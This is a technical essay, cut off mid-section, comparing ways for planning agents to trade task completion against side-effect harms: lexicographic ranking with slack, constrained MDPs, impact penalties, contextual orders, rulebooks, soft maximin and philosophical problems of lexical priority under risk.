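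One of these results is that the agent never needs to remember its past. For any policy that uses memory, some memoryless policy takes each action in each state as often as the original does, with later visits discounted. The two policies therefore have the same value on every objective. The planner only has to find the best visit frequencies, which it can do with a linear program like the one Pineda and colleagues used for slack.

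A constraint is appealing because people outside the project can set the bound and check it. For example, a city could require a delivery car to cause no more than one splash per hundred trips on average. To choose a weight instead, the city would need to know what a minute of the car's time is worth. To interpret slack under a harm-first ordering, it would need to know how few splashes the best possible car would cause. Wray and colleagues acknowledge that constrained MDPs may be the more general model, but they defend the lexicographic model as a compromise between what designers can express and how much computation the model takes.

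Ranking with slack over the whole policy means solving a series of constrained problems, so it differs from a constrained MDP mainly in where the bounds come from. A lexicographic planner computes them from the best achievable values, while the designer of a constrained MDP sets them directly and may choose bounds that no policy can meet.

If the designer also insists on a deterministic policy, even checking whether the bounds can be met is NP-hard. Szepesvári's proof uses a puzzle that works like this. A robot moves between N rooms connected by one-way passages and always leaves a given room by the same passage. It earns 1 each time it leaves its home room and nothing otherwise. If its route returns home after exactly N moves, its discounted total is

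1 + γᴺ + γ²ᴺ + … = 1/(1 − γᴺ)

An upper and a lower bound can together require exactly this total. A deterministic robot can meet both only by visiting every room once before it returns home. To decide whether the robot can meet the bounds, the planner would therefore have to solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which has no known efficient solution.

### Turning the limit into a price

The Lagrangian method tries to solve a constrained problem with ordinary MDP methods by putting a price λ on breaking the bound. For a bound b on the penalty, the planner minimises

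steps + λ(penalty − b)

and λ rises when the policy exceeds the bound and falls when the policy stays below it, though never below zero. At any fixed λ, the planner is minimising a weighted sum with w = λ. It is tempting to conclude that every constraint is equivalent to some weight, and that the designer only has to find it.

The three routes show why this fails. With a penalty bound of 5, the best policy takes A and C half the time each and averages 13 steps. The correct weight on the penalty is 0.6, but at that weight A, C and every mixture of the two have the same score. An ordinary MDP solver may well return A, whose penalty of 10 exceeds the bound. It may also return C, which meets the bound but takes 16 steps.

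Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If an opponent plays all three moves at random, every strategy does equally well, but a player who always chooses rock will lose once the opponent adapts. Similarly, the planner needs a policy that would still be good if λ changed in response. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* treats the same difficulty more generally. It shows that no fixed reward for states and actions can express a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs, and it reformulates these problems as a game between opposing players.

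An algorithm can adjust λ and the policy together. If the policy responds too quickly, it takes A whenever λ is below 0.6 and C whenever λ is above it, and never settles. Szepesvári recommends changing λ quickly and the policy slowly. In his simulation of a problem with two actions, the policy then converged on the correct mixture, though with some oscillation. When he changed λ more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. He wrote in 2020 that nearly all the papers using two speeds to learn constrained policies changed λ more slowly, and that he had not seen a complete analysis of the version he recommended.

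### What constraints lose

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* argues for ranking over constraints because a ranked MDP, like an ordinary one, has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every start state. A constrained MDP may have no such policy. Its best policy may have to randomise, and the right action in a state may depend on how often the agent starts in other states.

Suppose the bound on the robot's average penalty is 5 and every delivery begins at the fork. The robot then has to split its deliveries equally between A and C. Now suppose half of its deliveries start in a different room, which has no rug, and so have no penalty. The robot can then take A every time it starts at the fork and still average 5. Nothing about the fork or the rug has changed, but the robot now dirties the rug on all its trips from the fork instead of half of them.

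Szepesvári's example has the same structure. There are two states, and an agent in the left one can stay or move right. Moving right earns 1 on the main objective but loses 1 on the constrained one, which must average at least zero. Starting in the right state earns 1 on both. If the agent starts on the left at most half the time, it should always move. If it starts there three-quarters of the time, it should move with probability 1/3, and if it always starts there, it should never move.

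This behavior violates the independence axiom, because adding the same rug-free deliveries to both policies reverses the preference between them. Whether that is a fault depends on what the bound is for. A company with a yearly allowance for cleaning rugs may accept clean deliveries in one building offsetting dirty ones in another. The owner of the rug gets no benefit from clean deliveries elsewhere and would want a separate bound for trips that start at the fork.

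*Beyond Scalar Rewards* claims an advantage for ranking that holds only when the order is strict. With slack over the whole policy, the planner solves constrained problems, so it may also have to randomise and may choose differently for different start states. Wray and colleagues instead prune actions state by state. This keeps a deterministic policy that works from every state, but it can rule out the detours that the slack was meant to allow.

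The paper also compares the methods on a task where the agent can reach a target sooner by cutting through an unsafe region. The agent goes around the region under a harm-first ranking or a constraint that allows no risk. A constraint that allows some risk and the weighted penalty in the illustration both produce a shorter path that spends time inside the region.

### Impact penalties

Relative reachability and attainable utility, two general measures of side effects, are usually used as penalties in a weighted sum. The agent maximises r − βd, where r is the task reward, β is the weight, and d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. In relative reachability, d increases as the agent reduces its ability to reach other states. Breaking a vase, for example, puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. Saisubramanian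 and colleagues describe attainable utility, the basis of Nayebi's low-impact objective, as a generalisation of relative reachability.

A weight suits such measures because they also count changes that do no harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that relative reachability may penalise beneficial side effects as well as harmful ones, because it ignores what people want. An agent that ranked d above everything else would never break eggs to make an omelette. If it ranked d second, with no slack, it would smash a vase to finish its task a moment sooner.

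Suppose walking round the vase reduces task reward by 2 points, the omelette is worth 10, and breaking either the vase or the eggs gives d = 1. With any β between 2 and 10, the agent spares the vase and makes the omelette. A task-first planner with a slack between 2 and 10 would do the same. But if there are five vases and each requires its own detour, the slack has to be at least 10 to save them all, while a β of 3 still works. A weight sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid each unit of harm, whereas slack limits the total it can give up, so the designer has to revise the slack when the task gets longer.

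Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a weighted sum against their task-first planner on the box-pushing and driving grids. They adapted the relative reachability method because the original relied on assumptions that did not hold in their setting. They calculated d from a harm model that the agent had learned through random queries, in which a person gives the exact penalty for a randomly chosen state and action. They tried values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which had given the best trade-off in training.

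The weighted agent did poorly no matter how many queries it made. The task-first planner learned from the same kind of query and greatly reduced the harm with 500 of them. When the researchers gave the weighted agent a perfect model of the harm, it did much better and sometimes came close to their "Oracle", an agent that knows which actions are harmful and avoids them while completing its task.

This is evidence for ranking when the agent has an imperfect model of harm, but the two methods were not tested under equal conditions. The ranked planner had a slack calculated for each problem to be just enough to avoid all harm. The weighted agent had a single weight, which the researchers capped at 0.9 because they wanted the task to take priority. The large-weight result implies that, with a perfect model and avoidable harm, some higher β would have matched the Oracle exactly.

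Errors in the learned penalty may explain part of the difference. A weighted planner compares the size of the predicted penalty with the length of the detour, so it may drive over a rug if the model underestimates the damage. A ranked planner with enough slack takes the detour whenever the model predicts more damage on the direct route, however small the difference. But it would also take a long detour if the model wrongly predicted a tiny penalty for crossing bare floor.

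## The case against a single fixed ranking

Task-first planners, harm-first planners and weighted sums all apply the same priorities in every state, but people's priorities change with the situation. A driver who wants the fastest route at noon may want the least tiring one by evening. Some researchers therefore let the order of objectives vary from state to state. Others leave parts of the order unspecified, because people may not agree on how to rank two harms.

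### Different orders in different states

The lexicographic MDP of Wray and colleagues allowed priorities to change from the start, because the designer divides the states into groups and can order the same objectives differently for each group. In their driving tests, each state includes the car's previous and current intersections, whether the driver is tired and whether the car is driving itself, which it can do only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. Travel time comes first when the driver is alert, with 10 seconds of slack so that the planner can favour roads where the car can drive itself, and fatigue comes first when the driver is tired, with no slack. On a map of the streets north of Boston Common, the planner gave the alert driver a more direct route and the tired driver a longer one on which the car drives itself.

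A fatigue-first order does not work in every state, even though the model assigns almost no penalty for fatigue while the driver is alert. An alert driver becomes tired with probability 0.1 at each transition, and the planner looks ahead, so it would send a fresh driver on a long detour just to reduce the fatigue expected later. Changing the order between states avoids this, and no single pair of weights could reproduce that change in the paper's counterexample.

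### When the planner never settles

When the ranking of objectives varies by state, the planner can't solve the objectives once from top to bottom. The value of a state where the driver is alert depends on what the car will do once the driver is tired, and those later choices follow a different ranking. Lexicographic value iteration therefore solves one group of states at a time, holding the values of the other groups at their latest estimates, and cycles through the groups until the values stop changing, which may never happen.

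In an invented example, a robot carries a box between a kitchen, where harm avoidance ranks first, and a hall, where the task ranks first. Delivering from the kitchen brings a task reward of 2 and a harm penalty of 1, while delivering from the hall brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2. The robot can also walk from either room to the other. There is no slack, and γ is 0.95.

1. Suppose the current plan is to deliver from the hall. A robot in the kitchen then does less harm by delivering at once, with a penalty of 1 instead of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.
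2. Once the plan is to deliver from the kitchen, a robot in the hall earns more by walking there, for 1.9 instead of 1.
3. Once the hall sends the robot to the kitchen, a robot in the kitchen can avoid all harm by walking back, since it will then never deliver.
4. Once the kitchen sends the robot back, a robot in the hall has to deliver at once to earn anything, which is the plan in step 1.

No pair of fixed choices is right for both rooms, so the planner revises its plan forever.

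Wray and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption they call "proper partitions". It requires the group of states with the largest remaining error to converge first and then stay fixed while the others converge. Their example is a problem with a goal state, where the groups without the goal depend on the group that contains it. The driving tests probably satisfy the assumption. The paper describes drivers becoming tired but not recovering, and if a tired driver stays tired for the rest of the trip, the planner can settle the tired states before the alert ones. If drivers could recover by resting, each group would depend on the other, as the kitchen and hall do.

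They also describe the solution as a game. Each group of states is a player whose moves are the actions in its states, and the final policy is a Nash equilibrium, where no group could do better by changing only its own actions. The kitchen and hall have no such equilibrium in fixed actions. Even where an equilibrium exists, it shows only that each group does well by its own order, given what the others do.

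### Planning by context

Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, object that the earlier model gives designers no principled way to divide the states into groups. A road might belong to several groups at once because of its surface, the weather and the time of day. Solving the groups in sequence can also produce conflicting actions.

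The contextual lexicographic MDP, an alternative to a single fixed ranking, assigns each state to a context, such as "urban" or "highway". The context determines the order of the objectives and, if necessary, the reward functions. A separate ranking, Ω, orders the contexts, and a state that fits two contexts follows the higher-ranked one.

One of their test problems has an underwater robot, modelled on a sea animal called a salp, that collects chemical samples and deposits them elsewhere. It should avoid damaging coral and save its battery by staying out of eddy currents. Its three contexts, from highest to lowest in Ω, are:

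| Context | Where it applies | Order of objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Coral | Near coral while carrying samples | Coral, task, battery |
| Task | Everywhere else | Task, coral, battery |
| Eddy | In eddy currents | Battery, task, coral |

The planner then works in four stages:

1. For each context, it runs lexicographic value iteration over every state, as if that context applied everywhere.
2. It merges the results, so that each state takes its action from the policy for its own context.
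3. It checks whether the robot can still reach the goal from every state. To do this, it gives the goal a reward of 1 and all other states 0, and computes the value of the merged policy. A state with a value of zero has no path to the goal, which Rustagi and colleagues call a conflict.
4. If it finds a conflict, it takes the lowest-ranked context involved and replans that context and any below it, while the actions in higher contexts stay fixed. If the conflict remains, it includes the next context up and tries again.

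Conflicts arise because the planner computes each policy separately. For example, at the edge of a reef, the task policy might send a loaded robot straight across while the coral policy sends it back out to go around. The robot would then move back and forth between two states forever. The repair changes the task policy, because coral ranks higher, so the robot goes around the reef from the start.

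Rustagi and colleagues prove that the repair succeeds if a conflict-free policy exists under Ω. This condition matters because the repair never changes the policy for the highest context. When the planner reaches that context, it replans with the same order and actions as before, so it gets the same policy. If every route to the drop-off point damages coral, a loaded robot will wait beside the reef even after the repair. With contexts, the harm-first planner still tends to abandon its task, but only in states where avoiding harm comes first.

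### What the contextual planner achieved

The tests covered the underwater robot, a warehouse robot and a semi-autonomous taxi. Each problem had five instances, with 100 trials on each instance. The warehouse robot had to avoid slippery tiles and narrow corridors with people working in them. The taxi had to balance journey time against potholes and the use of roads where it could drive itself. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of conflicts, then the percentage of trials that reached the goal.

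| Method | Underwater | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts planned in sequence | 40.4 / 39.2 | 34.2 / 28.3 | 13.1 / 88.7 |
| Neural network with adjustable weights | 28.7 / 62.4 | 11.2 / 94.1 | 4.2 / 98.6 |
| Merged policies, no repair | 19.8 / 88.4 | 34.2 / 83.0 | 6.7 / 95.2 |
| Merged policies with repair | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| The same, with inferred contexts | 0 / 97.2 | 0 / 96.4 | 0 / 62.8 |

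Merging alone accounted for most of the improvement over planning in sequence, and the repair removed the remaining conflicts. Without the repair, a real TurtleBot robot making deliveries in an indoor mock-up of the warehouse did not reach its goal.

These figures don't show that changing the order is better than keeping it fixed. A planner with one order has only one policy, so it has no policies to merge and no conflicts between them. To compare changing orders with fixed ones, Rustagi and colleagues used a different measure, each method's worst result on any objective as a share of the best achievable. The contextual planner with known contexts scored highest in all three problems, and the methods it beat included a lexicographic planner that applied the top context's order everywhere. But this measure rewards balance, while a fixed ranking is designed to sacrifice lower objectives for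 higher ones. Some of the other methods did better on individual objectives.

The last row of the table covers a planner that had to infer which context applied where from ten demonstrations by a simulated expert. For each state in a demonstration, the planner looks for contexts whose policy would have taken the expert's action. Often more than one fits, and most states may not appear in any demonstration. When contexts are equally probable, the planner chooses the one that ranks higher in Ω.

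The taxi reached its goal in only 62.8 per cent of trials, even though the check found no conflicts. The check flags a conflict only when the goal is impossible to reach, so a policy that succeeds one time in ten passes. Rustagi and colleagues attribute the failures to wrongly inferred contexts and expect more demonstrations to help. The taxi's results also had a reported spread of about 36 percentage points. The demonstrations came from a simulated expert with perfect knowledge of every context, so demonstrations from people, who are less consistent, could well give worse results.

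### Objectives in a graph

A designer may know that two harms both matter more than speed without knowing which of them matters more. A ranked list can't represent this, but a graph can. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2022) represents the objectives as points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each arrow has its own slack, which limits how much of the higher objective the planner may give up to improve the lower one. The planner follows the arrows to a single last objective, then chooses the policy that does best on it within the limits set by all the earlier objectives.

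If the arrows between objectives form a chain, the result is a lexicographic MDP. If several objectives each point directly to the last one, the result is a constrained MDP, and those several objectives have no order among them.

Suppose a robot has three routes to its goal. The first dirties Ann's rug, a penalty of 8, but doesn't disturb Ben. The second leaves the rug clean but wakes Ben, also a penalty of 8. The third does 5 points of harm to each of them. If Ann's harm and Ben's harm each have an arrow to speed with a slack of 5, then of the three routes, only the third is allowed. With a slack of 3 on each, no route or random mixture of routes is allowed.

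The designer thus avoids ranking Ann above Ben but must still decide how much harm each may suffer, and it may be impossible to meet both limits together. Wray and colleagues limit their claim to constrained MDPs that have a solution. They simplify the problem by pruning actions state by state, and their proof assumes that every state has an action that satisfies the limits. This is true when one objective sets the limits, but two objectives on separate ribs may favour different actions, leaving none that satisfies both limits.

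One test of the method used a robot in a real home. The robot had to reach a goal quickly, spend time in a region it was meant to monitor and keep out of another region. Monitoring ranked first, avoidance second and the goal last. With no slack, the robot favored monitoring and incurred penalties for entering the forbidden region. With a slack of 100 on monitoring, it kept away from that region on its way to the goal. Slack can therefore change the robot's behavior considerably within one order, but the test does not show how the method handles unranked harms.

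### When neither harm outranks the other

Rulebooks, a method developed for self-driving cars, are designed for unranked harms. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) defines a rule as a function that measures how badly a possible outcome violates some requirement. Reaching the destination can also be a rule, as in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), so the task belongs to the same structure as the harms.

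Any two rules in a rulebook may be ranked, equal or incomparable. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives avoiding collisions and using turn signals correctly as an example of a ranked pair. According to *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), a rulebook corresponds to a weighted sum if all its rules have equal rank, and to a lexicographic order if every rule ranks above or below every other. Neither a weighted sum nor a lexicographic order can express incomparable rules.

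Equal and incomparable harms are easy to confuse, but you can distinguish them by slightly reducing one. Suppose someone cleans part of Ann's rug in advance, so that the first route does 7 points of harm instead of 8. If harm to Ann and harm to Ben are equal in rank, the robot should now take the first route, because 7 is less than 8. If the harms are incomparable, there may still be no better route.

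The robot still has to take some route. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022) converts the partial order into a list of objectives, each the probability of ending in a particular set of final states. One policy beats another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The planner searches for every policy that no other policy beats. This rules out clearly bad policies, such as one that dirties the rug and also wakes Ben, and leaves the choice among the rest to a person or to chance.

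The planner also needs to compare complete policies. Suppose a robot reconsiders at every step and accepts any switch between incomparable routes. It could start on the route that does 7 points of harm to Ann, switch to the one that wakes Ben, and then switch to a dirtier version of the first route that does 8 points of harm to Ann. Each switch looks permissible, but the final plan is worse than the original. The robot can avoid this by choosing one unbeaten policy and keeping to it.

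*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes earlier work that makes incomparable rules usable in another way, by listing every complete ranking compatible with the partial one. If the same route is best under all of them, nobody needs to resolve the disagreement. But five mutually incomparable rules have 120 possible rankings, which may favor different routes. The robot wakes Ben if Ann is ranked first and dirties the rug if Ben is. No strict ranking selects the third route, which shares the harm between them, and no weighted sum does either, because that route does 10 points of harm in total and each of the others does 8.

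### Compromise through a curved utility

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, propose a method that can select the third route. A strict maximin rule would judge each plan only by its worst objective. Their softer version takes every objective into account but gives losses much more importance than gains. It passes each objective's value x through a curve and adds the results:

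f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ if x is 0 or below

Each further loss on an objective counts for more than the one before. If 4 points of harm make one unit, each one-sided route scores 1 − e² ≈ −6.4. The shared route scores 2 × (1 − e^1.25) ≈ −5.0, so the robot takes it. No objective has permanent priority, and the one doing worst influences the decision most. Smith and colleagues suggest that this balance is a form of fairness if each objective represents one person's preferences.

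The curve also lies between a weighted sum and a ranking. A loss of 1 on one objective requires a gain of about 4.6 on another to offset it. A loss of 2 requires a gain of nearly 600, and a loss of 3 requires more than 190 million. So the agent will accept a minor harm for a moderate gain, but with serious harms it behaves almost as if harm avoidance ranked first.

But what counts as "minor" or "serious" depends on the units. The next table applies the curve to the original three routes. Every 2 steps beyond the fastest route count as one unit of delay, and the number of penalty points per unit of harm varies.

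| Penalty points per unit | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.7 | −2.9 | −19.1 | A |
| 4 | −11.2 | −8.1 | −19.1 | B |
| 2 | −147.4 | −55.3 | −19.1 | C |

The method can select route B, which no weight can select, but its result depends on the choice of unit as much as it would depend on a weight. Smith and colleagues assume that nobody can find a precise conversion rate between different moral values. Their curve still needs each value on a suitable scale, and they leave calibrating those scales to later work.

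They compared this curve with a lexicographic method that puts a threshold on the harm objective, using four small grid problems designed to test for side effects. The agent using the curve learned faster on three of the four, and the two methods performed equally well after training. They had expected the curve to cope better when they changed the scale of the rewards, but the evidence was mixed. When they rescaled the harm objective, the curve did better in 5 of 16 tests and worse in 2. These results concern mistakes made during learning, so they give no reason to expect less harm from a fully trained agent.

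### Who ranks the contexts?

The contextual planner still needs a fixed ranking, but of contexts. Its designer no longer has to rank coral above the task everywhere, but must rank the coral context above the task context, and Ω never changes. The orders within contexts can be just as contentious. In the car example from Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, avoiding uneven surfaces ranks above pedestrian safety in a construction zone, and many pedestrians would object to that. Rustagi et al. acknowledge that such priorities often rest on experts' subjective judgement and have serious ethical implications.

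One reply is that Ω affects far fewer decisions than a ranking of objectives does. The planner uses Ω only where contexts overlap, where inferred contexts tie or where their policies conflict. In all other states, it uses the local order. This makes disagreement less frequent, though people probably disagree most in the states where contexts overlap.

Local practice can fill some of the gaps. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting from a base order that is similar across countries, then adding rules and priorities for each jurisdiction from empirical studies or local data. This should work where a community has settled habits, such as how much room to leave parked cars. It helps less with Ann and Ben, who live in the same place and have good reasons to want different routes.

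Defenders of a fixed order can answer that many problems are not like this. In their paper on path finding for several robots, Rustagi and colleagues argue that users' preferences often give a clear order. Their argument is convincing when one person owns the robot, sets the task and bears the harm, as the owner of the rug does. That person can state an order and change it if the results are bad.

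A single fixed ranking is much harder to justify when the harms fall on different people. A designer who ranks Ann's rug above Ben's sleep has decided a dispute between them, and the robot will wake Ben on every delivery to avoid even a tiny mark on the rug. A partial order at least shows that the question is still open, so Ann and Ben, or someone with authority over both, can decide it before the robot sets off.

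## What small risks and near-ties do to a strict ranking

Even when one person owns the robot, sets its task and bears all the harm, a strict ranking can lead to choices that person would not want. Any difference between two plans on the higher objective, however small, decides which one the planner picks, and when outcomes are uncertain there is nearly always some difference.

Suppose a harm-first robot has two routes. One takes 16 steps and has a 0.0010 chance of injuring someone, and the other takes 1,000 steps and has a 0.0009 chance. The robot takes the long route. Over 10,000 trips, it walks nearly ten million extra steps and prevents one injury on average, a tradeoff its owner might accept. But it would make the same choice if the long route prevented only one injury in ten billion trips. If standing still carries no risk, the robot stands still instead of taking either route.

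Harm-first ordering seemed less fragile than task-first ordering because many plans can tie at a penalty of zero, leaving the task to decide between them. Those ties depend on a model in which most actions are certain to do no harm. When the planner uses estimated probabilities of injury, which are almost never exactly zero, the ties disappear and the task has hardly any influence on the choice of plan.

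Under task-first ordering without slack, the planner considers harm only when routes tie on the task, so a small error can make it ignore harm. Suppose two routes both take 10 steps, one of them over the rug, and the planner's estimate for the clean route is 0.001 too high. The planner finds no tie, ignores the penalty and sends the robot over the rug. Such errors occur even with a perfect model, because value iteration stops before its values are exact. At γ = 0.95, values that changed by at most 0.0001 in the last pass can still be wrong by 0.0019.

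The three-level order, which ranks delivery first, then harm, then speed, is just as sensitive to the chance of delivery. If a clean route succeeds with probability 0.990 and a route that ruins the rug succeeds with probability 0.991, the robot takes the second route, and it would do so even if that route injured someone.

### Infinite priority under risk

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute. According to absolutist theories, certain acts are wrong whatever good they would do. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how an absolutist should judge an act that might or might not be of a forbidden kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that the same problem affects every view that ranks one value above any amount of another, and that all three natural answers fail.

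One way to handle small risks is to forbid them all. Nearly every action has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise, so a person who must never risk breaking a promise would be allowed to do almost nothing. A harm-first planner without slack takes this approach, as does the Safety First axiom of *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. The planner still returns an action, because it picks the lowest risk available.

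Another answer applies the priority only when the violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the priority then has no practical effect.

The remaining answer sets a probability t above which the act is forbidden and below which large enough benefits can justify it. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* describes Smith and Jackson's objection to this answer. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only a sniper can stop them. The sniper's moral theory requires shooting deliberate attackers but forbids shooting anyone who is a threat by accident. Suppose t is 10 per cent and each skier has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent. Under this rule, the sniper should shoot each skier when they are considered separately, but should not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is about 17 per cent.

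The reverse happens when the higher value is something to achieve, like delivery in the three-level order. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who ranks great art above any amount of poverty relief. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has a chance just below t of producing a masterpiece. The donor ought to fund both artists, even though funding only one would be a mistake.

Huemer uses criminal courts as a real-world example. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, but the founders of any court system that convicts on less than certainty know that it will punish some innocent people. Delivery robots raise the same difficulty. If a robot is allowed a 0.001 risk of injury per delivery and takes the full risk each time, it has a 63 per cent chance of injuring at least one person in 1,000 deliveries.

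### What defenders of priority reply

Some absolutists apply the rule only to intended harm. A military pilot may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians, but he may know that he does not intend it to, so a rule against intending such deaths would allow him to act. Huemer reports Smith and Jackson's answer that people cannot be certain of their own intentions either. The restriction would not help with side effects anyway, because an agent does not intend effects that are missing from its task model, and so the rule would exempt every side effect.

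Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to defend a threshold. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Choosing a dominated option is hard to justify, because the other option offers at least as good a chance of reaching whatever level a person hopes for.

In his example, a person has tickets to a match but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise counts as better than any pleasure, and breaking one as worse than any disappointment. If there was no promise, the match is worth 20 and painting 5. If the probability of a promise is p, painting is worth at least 20 with probability p and the match with probability 1 − p, so painting dominates when p is at least 0.5. If the home team also has a one-in-three chance of losing, which would make the match worth −10, the threshold falls to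 0.4.

This provides a basis for the threshold, but the resulting threshold is lax. Tarsney accepts that 0.5 looks far too high for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person, and treats dominance as a minimum requirement to which stricter principles may be added. Dominance alone would let a robot make a delivery with a 0.001 chance of injury, but it would also allow one with a 0.4 chance.

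For the two skiers, he proposes judging each choice separately, without also calculating the risk for the pair. He admits the odd result that a sniper who could shoot the skiers one at a time is also permitted to shoot both with a single bullet, but a sniper who can only hit both at once is not. The proposal doesn't work well for a robot's designer, who installs one policy for all 1,000 deliveries and so makes a single choice about their combined risk.

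Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* examines how decision theory represents priority. If a death counts as infinitely bad, every action that might cause one has an expected value of minus infinity. A doctor choosing among three drugs whose chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 would then have no reason to prefer the safest. Ranked utilities, which lexicographic planners already use, avoid this problem by comparing the chances of death directly.

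Tiny differences can still decide the agent's choice, so Martin Smith also lets it ignore sufficiently small risks, an idea he takes from Chad Lee-Stronach. He warns that this could, at worst, make the whole framework collapse. One danger is that any risk looks small if it is divided finely enough. For example, a 1 per cent chance of injury can be divided into a hundred 0.01 per cent chances, each of a slightly different injury. Smith therefore proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. A robot's designer would then have to specify which accidents are abnormal.

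### Thresholds and slack

A threshold of 0.001 on the risk of injury gets the delivery robot moving again. Standing still and both routes all meet the threshold, so the planner chooses by task reward and takes the 16-step route. However, the planner no longer tries to reduce risk below the threshold. It would choose a 15-step route with a risk of 0.0010 over a 16-step route with no risk. If the safest route has a risk of 0.0011, just above the threshold, the robot stands still again.

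A slack of 0.001 has the same effect if standing still is safe. But suppose a robot parked in a busy corridor has a 0.002 chance of tripping someone, and no other option is safer. The slack then allows routes with a risk of up to 0.003. No option meets the threshold of 0.001, so a planner with a threshold goes back to comparing even the smallest differences in risk. Slack lets task completion still affect the choice in dangerous surroundings, but it also tolerates more risk there.

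In task-first planning, slack also restores ties that estimation errors have broken. If every estimate is wrong by at most e, the estimates for two equally good plans can differ by up to 2e, so a slack of 2e keeps every plan that truly ties for best. Errors can still change which plans fall just within the slack, but few owners will care about the difference between a delay limit of 2 steps and one of 2.001.

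The three-level order benefits most from slack. A slack of 0.01 on the chance of delivery is enough to save the rug, and the robot must still set off, because staying put would reduce its chance of delivery to zero.

### How "close enough" can cycle

A task-first planner that compares routes in pairs can have cyclic preferences, as the harm-first planner did with a slack of 8 penalty points. Suppose three routes take 10, 12 and 14 steps, with penalties of 8, 4 and 0. With a slack of 2 steps, the planner prefers the 12-step route to the 10-step route, and the 14-step route to the 12-step route, because the penalty is lower each time. But it prefers the 10-step route to the 14-step route, because a difference of 4 steps exceeds the slack.

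Measuring slack from the best available value removes the cycle, but the choice then depends on which routes exist. The last row of the table adds an 8-step route with a penalty of 12.

| Routes open (steps) | Within 2 steps of the fastest | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14 | 10, 12 | 12 |
| 12, 14 | 12, 14 | 14 |
| 8, 10, 12, 14 | 8, 10 | 10 |

Closing the 10-step route makes the robot switch from the 12-step route to the 14-step one, although it was not going to use the closed route. Opening a short cut instead makes it switch from 12 steps to 10, so the rug gets dirtier even though the robot does not take the short cut. Whether the robot prefers the 12-step route to the 14-step one therefore depends on which other routes are open. An owner who thinks of slack as a limit on wasted time may find this reasonable, since waste depends on the fastest route.

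### Rounding values into bands

Rounding avoids both problems. If the planner puts 10 to 12 steps in one band and 13 to 15 in the next, the 10-step and 12-step routes tie, and the robot takes the 12-step route because its penalty is lower. It still prefers 12 steps to 14 if the 10-step route closes. The planner ranks the rounded values strictly, so its preferences cannot cycle and do not depend on unused routes.

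Bands cause problems at their edges. If times are measured in fractions of a step and a boundary is set at 13, a route of 12.9 beats one of 13.1 regardless of harm, while routes of 10 and 12.9 tie. An estimation error of 0.001 near the boundary can decide the choice, just as it can under a strict ranking. Rounding makes this rarer but does not prevent it, and the designer has to choose boundaries that may mean nothing to the owner.

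For harm, the width of the lowest band matters most. Rounding to the nearest 0.001 makes risks of 0.0009 and 0.0010 equal, but standing still has zero risk and stays in a lower band, so the planner chooses it. The robot will move only if the lowest band includes some real risk. The planner must also round the total risk rather than the risk of each step. If it rounds a risk of 0.0004 per step down to zero, it treats a route of 1,000 steps as safe, although the route has a 33 per cent chance of causing harm.

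### Counting only the worst step

A worst-step cost, the kind Zhang and colleagues use, creates ties because many routes share the same worst step. Suppose each risky step has a 0.0001 chance of injuring someone, and the 16-step route contains ten such steps while the 1,000-step route contains nine. Their total risks are about 0.0010 and 0.0009, but their worst steps are equal, so the robot takes the shorter route. A route with 500 risky steps would also tie with them, although its chance of injury is nearly 5 per cent. The measure is therefore unsuitable for risks of injury, which add up over a route.

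Using worst-step costs also does little about small probabilities, because the planner minimises the expected cost of the worst step. Suppose two plans in Zhang and colleagues' grid both aim for the gateway with a cost of 30, but have chances of 0.010 and 0.009 of slipping into the gateway with a cost of 90. Their expected worst-step costs are 30.60 and 30.54, so a strict planner takes the second plan however much longer it is. A designer who adopts worst-step costs still has to choose a slack to prevent this.

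### When slack stops the agent from arriving

Slack applied to one action at a time can let an agent put off its task forever, as the box-pushing robot did when it could stand still. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this happens. In their simplest maze, the goal is two squares above the start, with a bad square between them. The direct path takes two moves, and a detour around the bad square takes four. Reaching the goal ranks first and earns a reward R, discounted by γ. Avoiding bad squares ranks second. The agent should take the detour.

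Absolute slack is the pruning rule of lexicographic value iteration, with δ as the allowance for each action. Two conditions have to hold:

- At the start, moving straight up is worth γR and turning onto the detour is worth γ³R. To allow the detour, δ must be at least γR(1 − γ²).
- Next to the goal, moving into it is worth R. Moving into the opposite wall leaves the agent where it is and is worth γR. To rule out the wall, δ must be less than R(1 − γ).

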